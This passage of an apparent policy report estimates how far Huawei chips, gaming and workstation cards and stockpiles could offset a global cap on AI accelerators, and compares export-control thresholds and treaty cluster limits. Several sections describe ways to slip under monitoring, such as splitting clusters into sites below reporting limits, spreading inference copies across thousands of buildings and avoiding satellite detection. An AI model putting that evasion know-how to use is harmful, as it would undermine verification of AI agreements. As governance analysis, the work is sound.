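Together, these cases show that Ascend chips can train a large model, but even a capable laboratory cannot count on them to do so. Software probably accounts for much of the difference, and it can greatly affect performance on identical hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which a rack of Nvidia GB300s produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

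Huawei has been trying to make its chips easier to use. In 2025 it promised to open-source most of CANN, its programming software. The Ascend 950 also supports a programming style closer to Nvidia's. More Chinese laboratories now use domestic hardware, which should help Huawei find and fix faults. But in 2026 Epoch AI still judged CANN to be years behind Nvidia's software and found that Chinese laboratories chose Nvidia chips when they could get them.

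### The roadmap to 2030

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each of the next two generations. The Ascend 960 would roughly match one H100 in rated speed, and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would match two. In September 2026 the company brought part of this schedule forward. According to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), the 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 instead of the fourth, and the 960PR in the third. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei also admitted supply could not keep up with demand.

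Most of the planned improvement has to come from using more silicon per chip. SMIC will make the 960 on the same process as the 950. The 970 will probably use the next process, N+4, which fits about 20 per cent more transistors per square millimetre. If Huawei doubles the 960's speed by using four 400-square-millimetre dies instead of two, the same wafer yields 12 chips instead of 25, and their total computing power stays about the same. Faster chips are easier to use for training, but making them this way barely increases the total computing power SMIC can produce.

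Huawei is counting on LogicFolding for its later chips. This technique splits a circuit between stacked layers of silicon, so signals travel a short distance up or down instead of a long way across the die, and the chip can run faster or use less power. Huawei reports that its first folded phone processor, in 2026, had 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre of the chip's footprint. The first folded Ascend is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack denser layers.

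Stacking does not save much silicon either, because the second layer also has to come from a wafer. It can even waste silicon, since pairing 400-square-millimetre dies at random would give a working stack only 12 per cent of the time at the defect rate in the yield example. Testing the dies first and joining only good ones would avoid much of that loss. China can still import many of the machines used for stacking, but some of those needed for more than two layers are under export controls.

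Chinese memory production is likely to grow faster than SMIC's technology improves. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories supply to Huawei, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte would rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, it would make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

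These forecasts depend on memory plans that companies have barely begun to carry out. Huawei will present its own HBM design at a conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), but much work remains between a design and producing millions of working stacks.

### The same factories under a global cap

The limit on transistor density would apply to any factory that had only DUV machines. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next two processes could reach 138 and then 164 million transistors per square millimetre, with each step harder and more expensive than the last. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips already fits 224 million. A laboratory that had to rely on chips made with only DUV machines would need more silicon and more electricity for the same work.

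SMIC's yields and capacity are a less reliable guide to what manufacturers outside China could produce. TSMC made 2.9 million dies for Huawei, in violation of export controls, before it stopped supplying them. If a cap left 7-nanometre production unrestricted, TSMC could make such chips openly, probably with fewer defects than SMIC's. Knowledge of the process is also spreading within China, where SMIC is licensing its two latest 7-nanometre processes to the manufacturer Hua Hong on government orders.

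China's state support for domestic chips may have no equivalent under a cap. A state fund put $2 billion into CXMT, the country's main memory manufacturer, and Beijing has pressed companies to replace Nvidia's products with domestic ones. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. A government that had agreed to a cap would have less reason to pay for ways around it, and a private firm might not build an expensive factory for slow chips if a later agreement could shut the factory down. But scarcity would give buyers everywhere a commercial reason to accept such chips, without any appeal to patriotism.

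The foreign stockpile was a one-off, but buyers could build another, of memory and finished chips, if governments announced a cap long before it took effect. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in the month between the announcement of the American controls and their enforcement, more than half of all the HBM China had stockpiled.

HBM supply could change the most. Under export controls, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell their HBM to Nvidia and other foreign customers, and Huawei doesn't get enough. A cap on leading accelerators would leave those three companies with HBM to sell. If the cap exempted chips made on older nodes, even those with HBM, the makers of exempt chips could buy that supply, and the number of wafers would become the main limit. At the yields assumed here, 60,000 wafers a month would be enough for 14 million Ascend 950s a year, with a combined rated speed equal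 to about 7 million H100s. That is eight times Huawei's output in 2026, but SMIC would have to stop making phone processors and everything else on those lines.

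## Estimates of the total capacity uncapped hardware could add

If a cap had halved Nvidia's output of AI chips in 2026, uncapped hardware would probably have restored about a tenth of the lost capacity, for both training and inference. Assumptions that favour substitution raise this to 38 per cent for training and 54 per cent for inference, while cautious ones put both below 1 per cent. These rates combine sales figures with guesses about how buyers and manufacturers would respond, so they are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting an outcome. A single training run needs only a small part of the total. About 300,000 gaming cards might match the computation used for most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026.

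### A forecast of Chinese stockpiling

The closest published forecast is a pre-2025 IAPS simulation, which estimates how many high-end gaming cards Chinese buyers could collect by 2035 if they tried to get as many as possible.

| Scenario | How buyers get the cards | IAPS' view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept small enough not to provoke stricter controls | Likely if limits on Chinese chipmaking work and export policy stays much the same |
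| Massive investment | Very large legal imports with broad access to the market | Implausible, because the US would react; an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, plus smuggling | The result of better policy |

IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut the number by about two-thirds. The stockpile would probably have a fifth or less of the computing power of China's own AI chips. IAPS still thought this would be enough to repeat the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to match the computation it expected GPT-5 to need.

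Purchases have gone faster than that. Chinese companies reportedly bought a million or more gaming and workstation cards within a year, and together these have about 22 per cent of the combined rated speed of China's domestic chips. So the forecast of a fifth has held up well so far, but it may not for much longer. If all three million RTX Pro 5500s that Nvidia might make in 2027 went to China, they would add at least 70 per cent as much rated speed as Huawei's 2026 output.

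The simulation overestimated how well gaming cards would compare with data-centre chips. IAPS expected data-centre chips' lead in training large models to grow only from threefold to fivefold by 2035, but Nvidia's B300 already has about 11 times the rated speed of an RTX 5090. Gaming cards have also lost their price advantage.

Chinese firms bought the cards anyway, for reasons IAPS had partly foreseen. It had argued that demand for gaming cards would depend on how easily Chinese companies could get domestic chips, smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. Orders for workstation cards reached the millions in 2026, when smuggled and rented chips were both getting scarcer.

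The simulation is less informative about a global cap, under which buyers outside China would also want the same cards. Since 2022, only about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to China and 72 per cent to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### How many graphics cards there are

The world buys about 47 million graphics cards a year:

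| Quarter | Cards sold |
|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 12.0 million |
| October to December 2025 | 11.5 million |
| January to March 2026 | about 11.4 million |
| April to June 2026 | 12.5 million |

The first figure is from Peddie (2025), *Global add-in board market*, the second is from I-Connect007, and the last is from Peddie, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*. The figure for early 2026 is calculated from the 10 per cent rise in the next quarter. Nvidia had 92 per cent of the market in late 2025, according to TechSpot, so the supply of cards under a cap would depend largely on one company's plans.

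Most of these cards are of little use to a laboratory. Sales of $8.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025 averaged about $730 per card, far below the price of an RTX 5090. If the average card performs 60 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 6 per cent of an H100's speed, a year's sales would equal 2.8 million H100s. Laboratories that bought every graphics card in the world for a year would get about an eighth of the total rated speed of Nvidia's 2026 accelerators, and many of the cards would have too little memory for the work.

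Perhaps 5 per cent of the cards sold, or 2.4 million a year, have the speed and memory to interest a large AI buyer. That share is an assumption, since the sales reports do not break down the market this way. Gamers may still compete for these cards when prices rise. Peddie found that sales of high-end cards jumped in the spring of 2026 as prices rose, and suggested that consumers were buying before prices rose further.

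The number of cards already in people's computers is less certain. In December 2025, Jon Peddie Research forecast that it would reach 152 million by 2029. In its next report, the firm raised that to 172 million while predicting a steeper fall in sales, and it later forecast 193 million for 2030. If there are 170 million cards and the average one has 4 per cent of an H100's speed, their combined speed equals that of about 7 million H100s. But they are scattered across homes and offices, and a buyer would have to find the good ones one at a time.

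### What the cap removes

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Halving that output would remove 2.95 million chips, or 11.5 million H100-equivalents.

The 11.5 million overstates the loss of training capacity, because it credits each chip with its best total processing performance. For the B300, that means 4-bit arithmetic:

4-bit: 13,500 × 4 ÷ 15,840 = 3.4 H100s

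16-bit, common in training: 2,250 ÷ 990 = 2.3 H100s

Reducing the 11.5 million in the same proportion gives about 7.7 million H100s' worth of training.

The figure of 7.7 million is too low for inference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares this growth with a 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit computing capacity. The year's new chips added 3.6 times the starting inference capacity but only 1.6 times the starting 8-bit capacity, so they did about 2.25 times as much inference per unit of 8-bit capacity as the older stock. If the older stock performed like H100s, the removed chips represent 7.7 million × 2.25, or about 17 million H100s' worth of inference.

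### Extra use before factories change over

The next table gives estimates of how much more uncapped hardware would go to AI in the first year, before any factory switches from capped chips to uncapped ones. The third column shows only the increase caused by the cap. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents equal 8 per cent of the capacity removed, but Huawei would make those chips anyway.

| Hardware | Available in a year | Extra used for AI because of the cap | Rated speed in H100s | Training (factor) | Inference (factor) |
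|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gaming cards | 2.4 million | 1 million | 210,000 | 105,000 (0.5) | 315,000 (1.5) |
| Workstation cards | 3 million | 300,000 | 75,000 | 45,000 (0.6) | 113,000 (1.5) |
| Ascend chips | 1.5 million | 75,000 | 38,000 | 28,000 (0.75) | 49,000 (1.3) |
| Older accelerators due to retire | 290,000 | 290,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 (1.0) | 171,000 (1.9) |
| Desktops with shared memory | No reliable count | 200,000 | 25,000 | 0 | 15,000 (0.6) |
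| Total | | | 438,000 | 268,000 | 663,000 |

Each training factor is the hardware type's assumed utilisation relative to the 40 per cent assumed for leading accelerators. An inference factor above 1 means the hardware runs models better than expected from its arithmetic speed, usually because it has plenty of memory bandwidth. The factor of 1.5 for gaming and workstation cards is a compromise, because they run small models well and very large ones badly.

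The numbers of extra units are judgements. A million gaming cards would be more than 40 per cent of the fast ones sold in a year, and AI companies could probably get that many only by paying much more than gamers do. The figure for workstation cards is low because AI companies would buy most of Nvidia's limited output even without a cap. Ascend production can't grow much because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce. The table has no row for cards refitted with more memory because each one uses up an ordinary gaming card.

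The world's AI chips had the combined speed of more than 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI finds that this total has grown about 3.3-fold a year. That rate implies that buyers added only about 90,000 H100-equivalents in 2021, so keeping five-year-old chips in service preserves very little capacity.

The total is 3.5 per cent of the lost training capacity (268,000 ÷ 7.7 million) and 3.9 per cent of the lost inference capacity.

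### Turning freed wafers into cards

The main increase would come from the factories that the cap left with spare capacity. A B300 contains two logic dies near the maximum size, while an RTX 5090 or RTX Pro 5500 contains one that is almost as large. The wafers for one B300 could therefore supply about two cards, so the wafers for 2.95 million accelerators could supply about 5.9 million.

| Share of freed wafers used for workstation cards | Extra cards | Leakage rate, training | Leakage rate, inference |
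|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| Half | 2.95 million | 9% | 10% |
| All | 5.9 million | 15% | 17% |

Using every freed wafer for cards would roughly quadruple leakage but still leave about five-sixths of the cap's effect in place, because a card does much less useful AI work than a capped chip with the same area of silicon.

SemiAnalysis' measurements support the inference estimate for large models. The B200 had a 15-fold lead over a workstation card on Qwen 3.5 397B, so replacing each removed accelerator with two cards would restore 2/15, or 13 per cent, of the lost capacity. The table implies the same figure for the freed wafers alone. On models that run well on a single card, the B200's lead was at most about fivefold, so two cards would restore 40 per cent or more.

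Memory and electricity would probably not prevent the switch. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM. If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as graphics memory, the same area could supply 864 gigabytes of graphics memory. Two RTX Pro 5500s need only 168. The two cards would also draw slightly less power than the B300 they replaced, so data centres planned for accelerators could power them.

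The time needed to convert the freed capacity is a more serious obstacle. Part of that capacity would be on the 3-nanometre lines meant for Nvidia's next generation, so Nvidia would have to redesign its cards or TSMC would have to move equipment. Phone makers would also bid for the wafers. The middle estimate therefore assumes that half of the wafers become cards.

### Low, middle and high leakage rates

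| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards diverted to AI | 250,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Freed wafers used for cards | None | Half | All |
| Other extra workstation cards | None | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Extra Ascends or similar chips | None | 75,000 | 4 million |
| Usual service life of accelerators | 6 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| Extra desktops | None | 200,000 | 500,000 |
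| Inference factor for cards | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| **Leakage rate, training** | **0.7%** | **9%** | **38%** |
| **Leakage rate, inference** | **0.8%** | **10%** | **54%** |

In the high case, half of the training leakage comes from 4 million extra accelerators made on older process nodes. They would need about 16 million of the 24 million HBM stacks that the cap would free. Manufacturers could add these accelerators only if the cap exempted them and the manufacturers could buy the memory. American export rules currently prevent Huawei from doing so. Without these accelerators, the high estimate for training falls to about 19 per cent.

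The products made from the freed wafers matter most in the middle case. For inference, model size also matters. The high case assumes that most users are content with models that fit on one or a few cards. With the middle case's lower inference factor, the high case's leakage rate would be 36 per cent instead of 54.

The calculation covers only Nvidia's accelerators. Nvidia's chips account for just over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. If output is split in the same proportion, halving every maker's output would remove about 19 million H100-equivalents instead of 11.5 million. The same uncapped hardware would replace a smaller share of the lost capacity, about 6 per cent of training in the middle case. But the wider cap would also free more wafers, so the figure is probably between 6 and 9 per cent.

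The leakage rate could also fall over time. New AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If Nvidia's output would have grown at that rate, a cap fixed at half of its 2026 level would remove 46 million H100-equivalents in the second year, four times as many as in the first. Uncapped capacity would have to increase just as fast to keep the leakage rate the same. It might if chipmakers built the factories they had planned for accelerators and used them to make cards.

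### The largest cluster one actor could build

Leakage rates are worldwide figures, so a low rate does not rule out a large cluster in one place. Someone building a cluster can also use any uncapped card, including those Nvidia would have made anyway.

Estimates of the compute used in frontier training runs have recently come down. The largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If runs had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest would now use several times as much. But in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases much less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that some of these models had advanced the frontier.

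Some runs may be larger. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that Anthropic's next large model may take 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are an outsider's guesses, but they give an idea of the upper range. The table shows how much hardware each run would need to finish in 90 days, assuming 20 per cent utilisation for the RTX 5090 and 40 per cent for the B300, as in the cost comparison.

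| Training run | FLOP | RTX 5090s | Power for the RTX 5090s | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 306,000 | 0.26 GW | 14,300 |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 920,000 | 0.8 GW | 43,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 million | 1.3 GW | 71,000 |
| Anthropic's next large model (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 million | 3.9 GW | 214,000 |

One actor's share of uncapped hardware might resemble the largest laboratory's share of accelerators. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, more than any other laboratory in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI puts this at 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply. If one company got 15 per cent of the three million workstation cards that Nvidia might make in 2027, it would have 450,000. At 25 per cent utilisation, these could perform about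 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, enough for most of the 2026 Claude models even if the cap caused no leakage.

Nobody has shown that so many cards can train one model together. The Pluralis run used about 100 machines at a time. If utilisation fell to 5 per cent, 450,000 cards would perform only about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company would also rarely devote all its hardware to one run. OpenAI used about half of its capacity in 2025 to serve customers, and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs.

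*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives two reasons to worry less about such clusters: there are probably too few consumer cards for a large stockpile, and a buyer who took a big share of them would be easy to notice. The first reason looks weaker if a frontier model takes only 10²⁶ FLOP, because 306,000 cards are less than 1 per cent of a year's graphics card sales. The second holds up better, because the same order would take about 13 per cent of the fast cards and the cluster would draw as much power as a large data centre.

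The smaller runs have alarmed some people who hope to verify limits on AI by monitoring large clusters. backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for such agreements, because unmonitored computing power could become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers expected. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. Nesov estimates that a model as capable as Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP to train, even with the better training methods developed in 2026.

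A laboratory that already owns accelerators does not need a cluster of gaming cards. The 14,300 B300s in the first row are a small fraction of what OpenAI or Google DeepMind uses, and a cap on production would not remove existing chips. Large clusters of uncapped cards matter more for companies or governments that cannot get accelerators, or that want to train a model where inspectors are not looking.

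Total capacity may matter more to the leading laboratories than the size of any one cluster. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains Anthropic's recent progress, and 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run. Kaplan adds that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Much of that work consists of separate jobs, which suit weakly connected hardware.

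## Extending a cap by performance, memory or product type

Graphics cards account for most of the leakage in the middle estimate. If a cap also covered gaming and workstation cards, including those made from wafers the cap frees up, leakage would fall from about 10 per cent to about 1.5 per cent for both training and inference. But it is hard to define those cards in a way that chip designers cannot get around and that does not ration every gaming computer.

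### Speed and density

The American export rules contain the most detailed lines in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the thresholds in October 2023, and later rules, such as one in the Federal Register (2025), added notes to them. A data-centre chip needs a licence for China and certain other countries if it fits any row of this table:

| Total processing performance (TPP) | Performance density |
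|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |

A chip for other uses needs a licence only if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The next table shows how existing hardware compares with the thresholds. The densities are based on assumed logic die areas of 814 square millimetres for the H100 and H20, 826 for the A100, 750 for the RTX 5090 and RTX Pro 5500, and 609 for the RTX 4090D.

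| Hardware | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 19 | 3.35 TB/s | Yes |
| A100 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 2.0 TB/s | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 4.0 TB/s | Yes |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 10 | 1.6 TB/s | Probably not |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 8.9 | 1.8 TB/s | No |
| RTX 4090D | 4,700 | 7.7 | 1.0 TB/s | No |
| RTX Pro 5500 | 3,360 to 4,800 | 4.5 to 6.4 | 1.4 TB/s | No |
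| AMD Ryzen AI Halo | 976 | Not published | 0.27 TB/s | No |

The RTX 5090's TPP comes from Nvidia's advertised 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, which the rule excludes, so it is halved and then multiplied by the 4-bit length to give a TPP of about 6,700. By TPP the card equals 0.42 of an H100, although it has only 0.21 of an H100's speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

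A global cap that applied the data-centre thresholds to every chip would catch everything in the table except the H20 and the AMD machine. These thresholds are harder to avoid than a limit on speed alone because they also limit density. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need a density below 1.6, so its designer would have to spread the circuits over 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, almost four dies of the largest size a factory can make.

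However, density does not count for chips with a TPP below 1,600. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,590 would together match an H100's rated speed and fall outside the rule. At the RTX 5090's density, each would take up only about 180 square millimetres, and small dies lose less silicon to defects. A factory could therefore get at least as much rated speed from a wafer of these chips as from a wafer of RTX 5090s. Buyers would need more servers and have less memory on each card, which would hurt training most. A regulator could close the gap by lowering the 1,600 floor, but that floor also keeps ordinary computers out of the rule.

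The level of the cap determines how weak the remaining hardware is. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between the best controlled and the best uncontrolled Nvidia chips at 23.6 times, which means a buyer would need 24 uncontrolled chips to match one leading chip. They calculate that the recent American changes could shrink the gap to 3.54 times, in which case a buyer would need four.

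### Memory and links

A cap based on arithmetic performance does not cover the H20. The January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also limits "total DRAM bandwidth" to 6,500 gigabytes per second.

No uncapped hardware comes near that bandwidth. A limit of 1,500 gigabytes per second would cover the RTX 5090, the A100, the H20 and the Ascend 950PR, but leave the RTX Pro 5500 just below it. A designer could comply by fitting slower memory, but this would also slow decode, which would give the regulator much of what it wanted. Splitting one chip into two would help the designer less than it would under a limit on arithmetic, because each new chip has to store and read its own copy of the model.

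HBM is easier to check than bandwidth because an inspector can see it in the package. The 2023 rule warns chip factories that an order from a Chinese company for a chip with "more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM)" probably needs a licence. The RTX 5090 has about 92 billion transistors but no HBM, so it would not trigger the warning, and neither would any other graphics card in the table. Designers could also avoid the warning by leaving HBM out, as Huawei appears to have done with the 950PR.

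A limit on the speed of links between chips would cover even less of the uncapped hardware. One lightly controlled category in the American rules starts at 150 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, while the RTX 5090's slot carries about 128. A limit at that level would cover chips like the H800, whose links Nvidia had already slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. For gaming cards, it would mainly be a precaution against makers adding fast links once laboratories became important customers.

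### Product type

The American exemption for gaming cards applies only to products "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". This allowed Nvidia to sell the RTX 4090D in China without a licence. The same silicon in a data-centre product would have needed one because its performance density is 7.7.

Gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more can still reach China through a licence exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* requires the exporter to notify the bureau at least 25 days before the first shipment. The notice gives the card's TPP and density and includes a data sheet or other evidence of how the maker designed and marketed the card. The bureau may then require a licence. Later shipments to the same customer need no new notice unless they exceed the quantity or value stated in the first.

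The exporter does not have to file this notice if the TPP is below 4,800. A designer can use the exemption by keeping the TPP under that figure and selling the card for workstations, as Nvidia does with the RTX Pro 5500.

### Total capacity in one place

A limit on clusters applies whatever a maker calls its product. The MIRI draft would require monitoring for any group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. In the treaty text for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have links between machines totaling more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over any network. The text measures capacity by TPP, so 38 RTX 5090s would exceed the limit.

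According to the notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, individuals very rarely own that much hardware, and 25 gigabits per second is faster than internet connections outside data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical thresholds in four of the eight proposals they compared: the MIRI draft, the "pause button" proposal, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The last column expresses each monitoring or licensing limit as a number of RTX 5090s, based on TPP for the MIRI draft and 16-bit speed for the others.

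| Proposal | Training banned above | Clusters monitored or licensed above | Clusters banned above | RTX 5090s needed to reach the monitoring or licensing limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | No figure | 38 |
| "Pause button" | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure | |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 480 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 4,800 |

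A limit in FLOP/s can apply to gaming cards as easily as to accelerators, unless the treaty's definitions exclude them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, sets a moratorium threshold and also defines "advanced hardware", so its treatment of gaming cards could depend on that definition.

The highest of these limits would miss some important clusters. Ansari describes a US order, revoked in 2025, that required reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. At 16 bits, 306,000 RTX 5090s would have a combined speed of 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is below that limit, even though they might be enough to train most of the Claude models released in 2026.

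### Why a cluster limit restrains training more than inference

Suppose the MIRI limit is in force and someone owns 37 RTX 5090s, one fewer than would need monitoring. At 20 per cent utilisation, they would take about 75 days to perform 10²² FLOP, the point at which the draft requires monitoring of a training run. They would take 20 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which it bans training.

To complete a larger run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, a laboratory would have to combine about 8,300 such sites, all exchanging updates over slow links. If the losses from splitting up a run kept growing as Epoch AI calculated, it would need several times as many. The operation would also be illegal, however far apart the sites were, because they would be working together over a network.

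The cards' memory makes such a scheme more plausible. Together, 37 RTX 5090s have 1,184 gigabytes, just enough to train a model with 70 billion weights. Each site could then hold a full copy of the model and synchronise with the others only rarely. The MIRI draft therefore also limits the accelerator memory in a cluster, to prevent illicit distributed training.

Inference needs no such cooperation. The same 37 cards have more than enough memory to run a very large model such as GLM-5.2. A company could put a copy in each of 8,300 buildings and send every customer to a different one. Each site would stay below the limit, and separate copies that exchange no data probably would not count as working together. To restrict this, a treaty would have to limit how many cards one owner may have across all sites, or control access to the models.

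Inspectors also have to find the clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot undisguised data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling.

Gaming cards are easier to spot for a given amount of computation because they use more power. Ten megawatts would supply about 11,600 RTX 5090s at 860 watts each, with the combined 16-bit speed of only 2,500 H100s. At 20 per cent utilisation, they could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Training on a hidden cluster of that size could break the MIRI draft's ban, but it would use far less computation than a leading laboratory's runs.

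### Whether to exempt gaming cards

In *Part III* of a series on chips that can enforce rules on their own use, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that an international agreement could probably exempt gaming cards, because the number of cards is limited, any large buyer would be visible, and data-centre inspections and intelligence agencies would soon detect large-scale use by a state or major company. Regulators could also ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. Restricting new cards would do little about small-scale misuse, because nobody could realistically recall the ones already in people's homes.

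The proposed exemption would depend on governments making reasonable efforts to stop any one buyer from stockpiling cards and to keep the cards from being useful in large clusters. One option is a small tax on cards that have fast networking or can run arbitrary software, which would favour products more like game consoles.

The workstation card orders of 2026 are the main evidence against an exemption. Aarne and Petrie observed that major companies did not use cheap consumer cards, for legal and practical reasons. A year and a half later, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were ordering millions of exempt cards. Downing describes such cards and chips rented abroad as China's two routes to Nvidia computing power. The orders suggest that companies avoid exempt hardware only while they can get something better, which many could not do under a cap.

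The orders are weaker evidence against the argument about visibility, because journalists reported the buyers' names and approximate quantities within weeks. The purchases went ahead because they were legal, and a treaty that banned stockpiling would have given governments grounds to stop them. The RTX Pro 5500 is also a workstation card with 84 gigabytes of memory, not a gaming card, so an exemption limited to cards with 32 gigabytes or less would not have covered it. Workshops could still add memory to exempt cards, but probably not to millions of them.

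IAPS takes a position between the two. It advised the US government to replace the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips eventually, but to keep it for now because designers could exploit any precise technical definition proposed so far. In the meantime, it wanted the government to refuse licence exceptions for any future gaming card well suited to large AI workloads. The RTX Pro 5500's TPP seems likely to be below 4,800. If so, refusing exceptions would not have affected it, because a card below that level needs no exception.

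IAPS also identified the weak point in its own advice. Chipmakers normally want gaming cards to be poor at AI, so that companies buy the more expensive data-centre chips instead. IAPS warned that chipmakers could start wanting gaming cards to be good at AI if consumer cards became the only way to sell into China's AI market. By late 2026 that had largely happened, and a global cap would create the same incentive everywhere.

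### The mining limiter

Exempting gaming cards would be safer if they could run games but not do useful AI work. Nvidia tried a similar separation in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up its gaming cards. It gave new cards a limiter meant to detect mining and slow it down without slowing games, but miners found ways to recover the lost speed.

AI work would probably be harder for a limiter to detect than mining. Games also use the matrix units in Nvidia's cards, for example to sharpen images, so the limiter would have to distinguish one kind of matrix multiplication from another. A laboratory with thousands of cards would also have more money and better engineers than most miners for getting around the limiter.

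Permanently disabling part of the chip is more robust, because software cannot restore the disabled processor units, but it also slows games. Blocking only certain instructions is weaker, because users can recompile their software to avoid them, as Xing did with the CMP 170HX mining card. Nvidia already slows AI arithmetic on its gaming cards, but the *Puro-2B* team still chose RTX 5090s on cost.

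### How many buyers a wider cap would reach

The number of people affected depends mostly on where the threshold falls among gaming cards. By Nvidia's advertised speeds, the RTX 5070 has a TPP of about 1,980 and the RTX 5060 Ti about 1,520, so a threshold of 1,600 would fall between these two popular cards. The estimates below start from sales of 47 million graphics cards a year.

| Line | Graphics cards covered each year | Basis |
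|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | At most 2.4 million | The 5 per cent of sales assumed to interest large AI buyers |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 or more | About 16 million | Assumes a third of sales |
| Any chip with matrix-multiplication units | More than 40 million, plus many laptops and Macs | Nvidia's 92 per cent market share |

There are no published figures for how these sales divide between gamers, studios and laboratories. If gamers buy 80 per cent of the 2.4 million fastest cards, one each, the highest threshold would affect about 1.9 million gamers a year. If studios, universities and small laboratories buy the rest, four each, it would also affect about 120,000 organisations. The middle threshold would affect well over ten million people, most of whom have no interest in AI.

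Regulators could count gaming cards toward the cap without reducing how many are made, by reserving a share of the cap for ordinary buyers. If all 2.4 million cards had the RTX 5090's TPP, they would use up about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 9 per cent of a cap that halved Nvidia's 2026 output. Buyers of accelerators would then bear most of the burden.

A purchase limit could protect that share. If each customer could buy four cards without registering, gamers and most studios would barely notice. A laboratory that wanted 306,000 cards would need 76,500 people to buy them on its behalf. Gamers Nexus found that such middlemen exist, but secretly recruiting tens of thousands of them would be very difficult.

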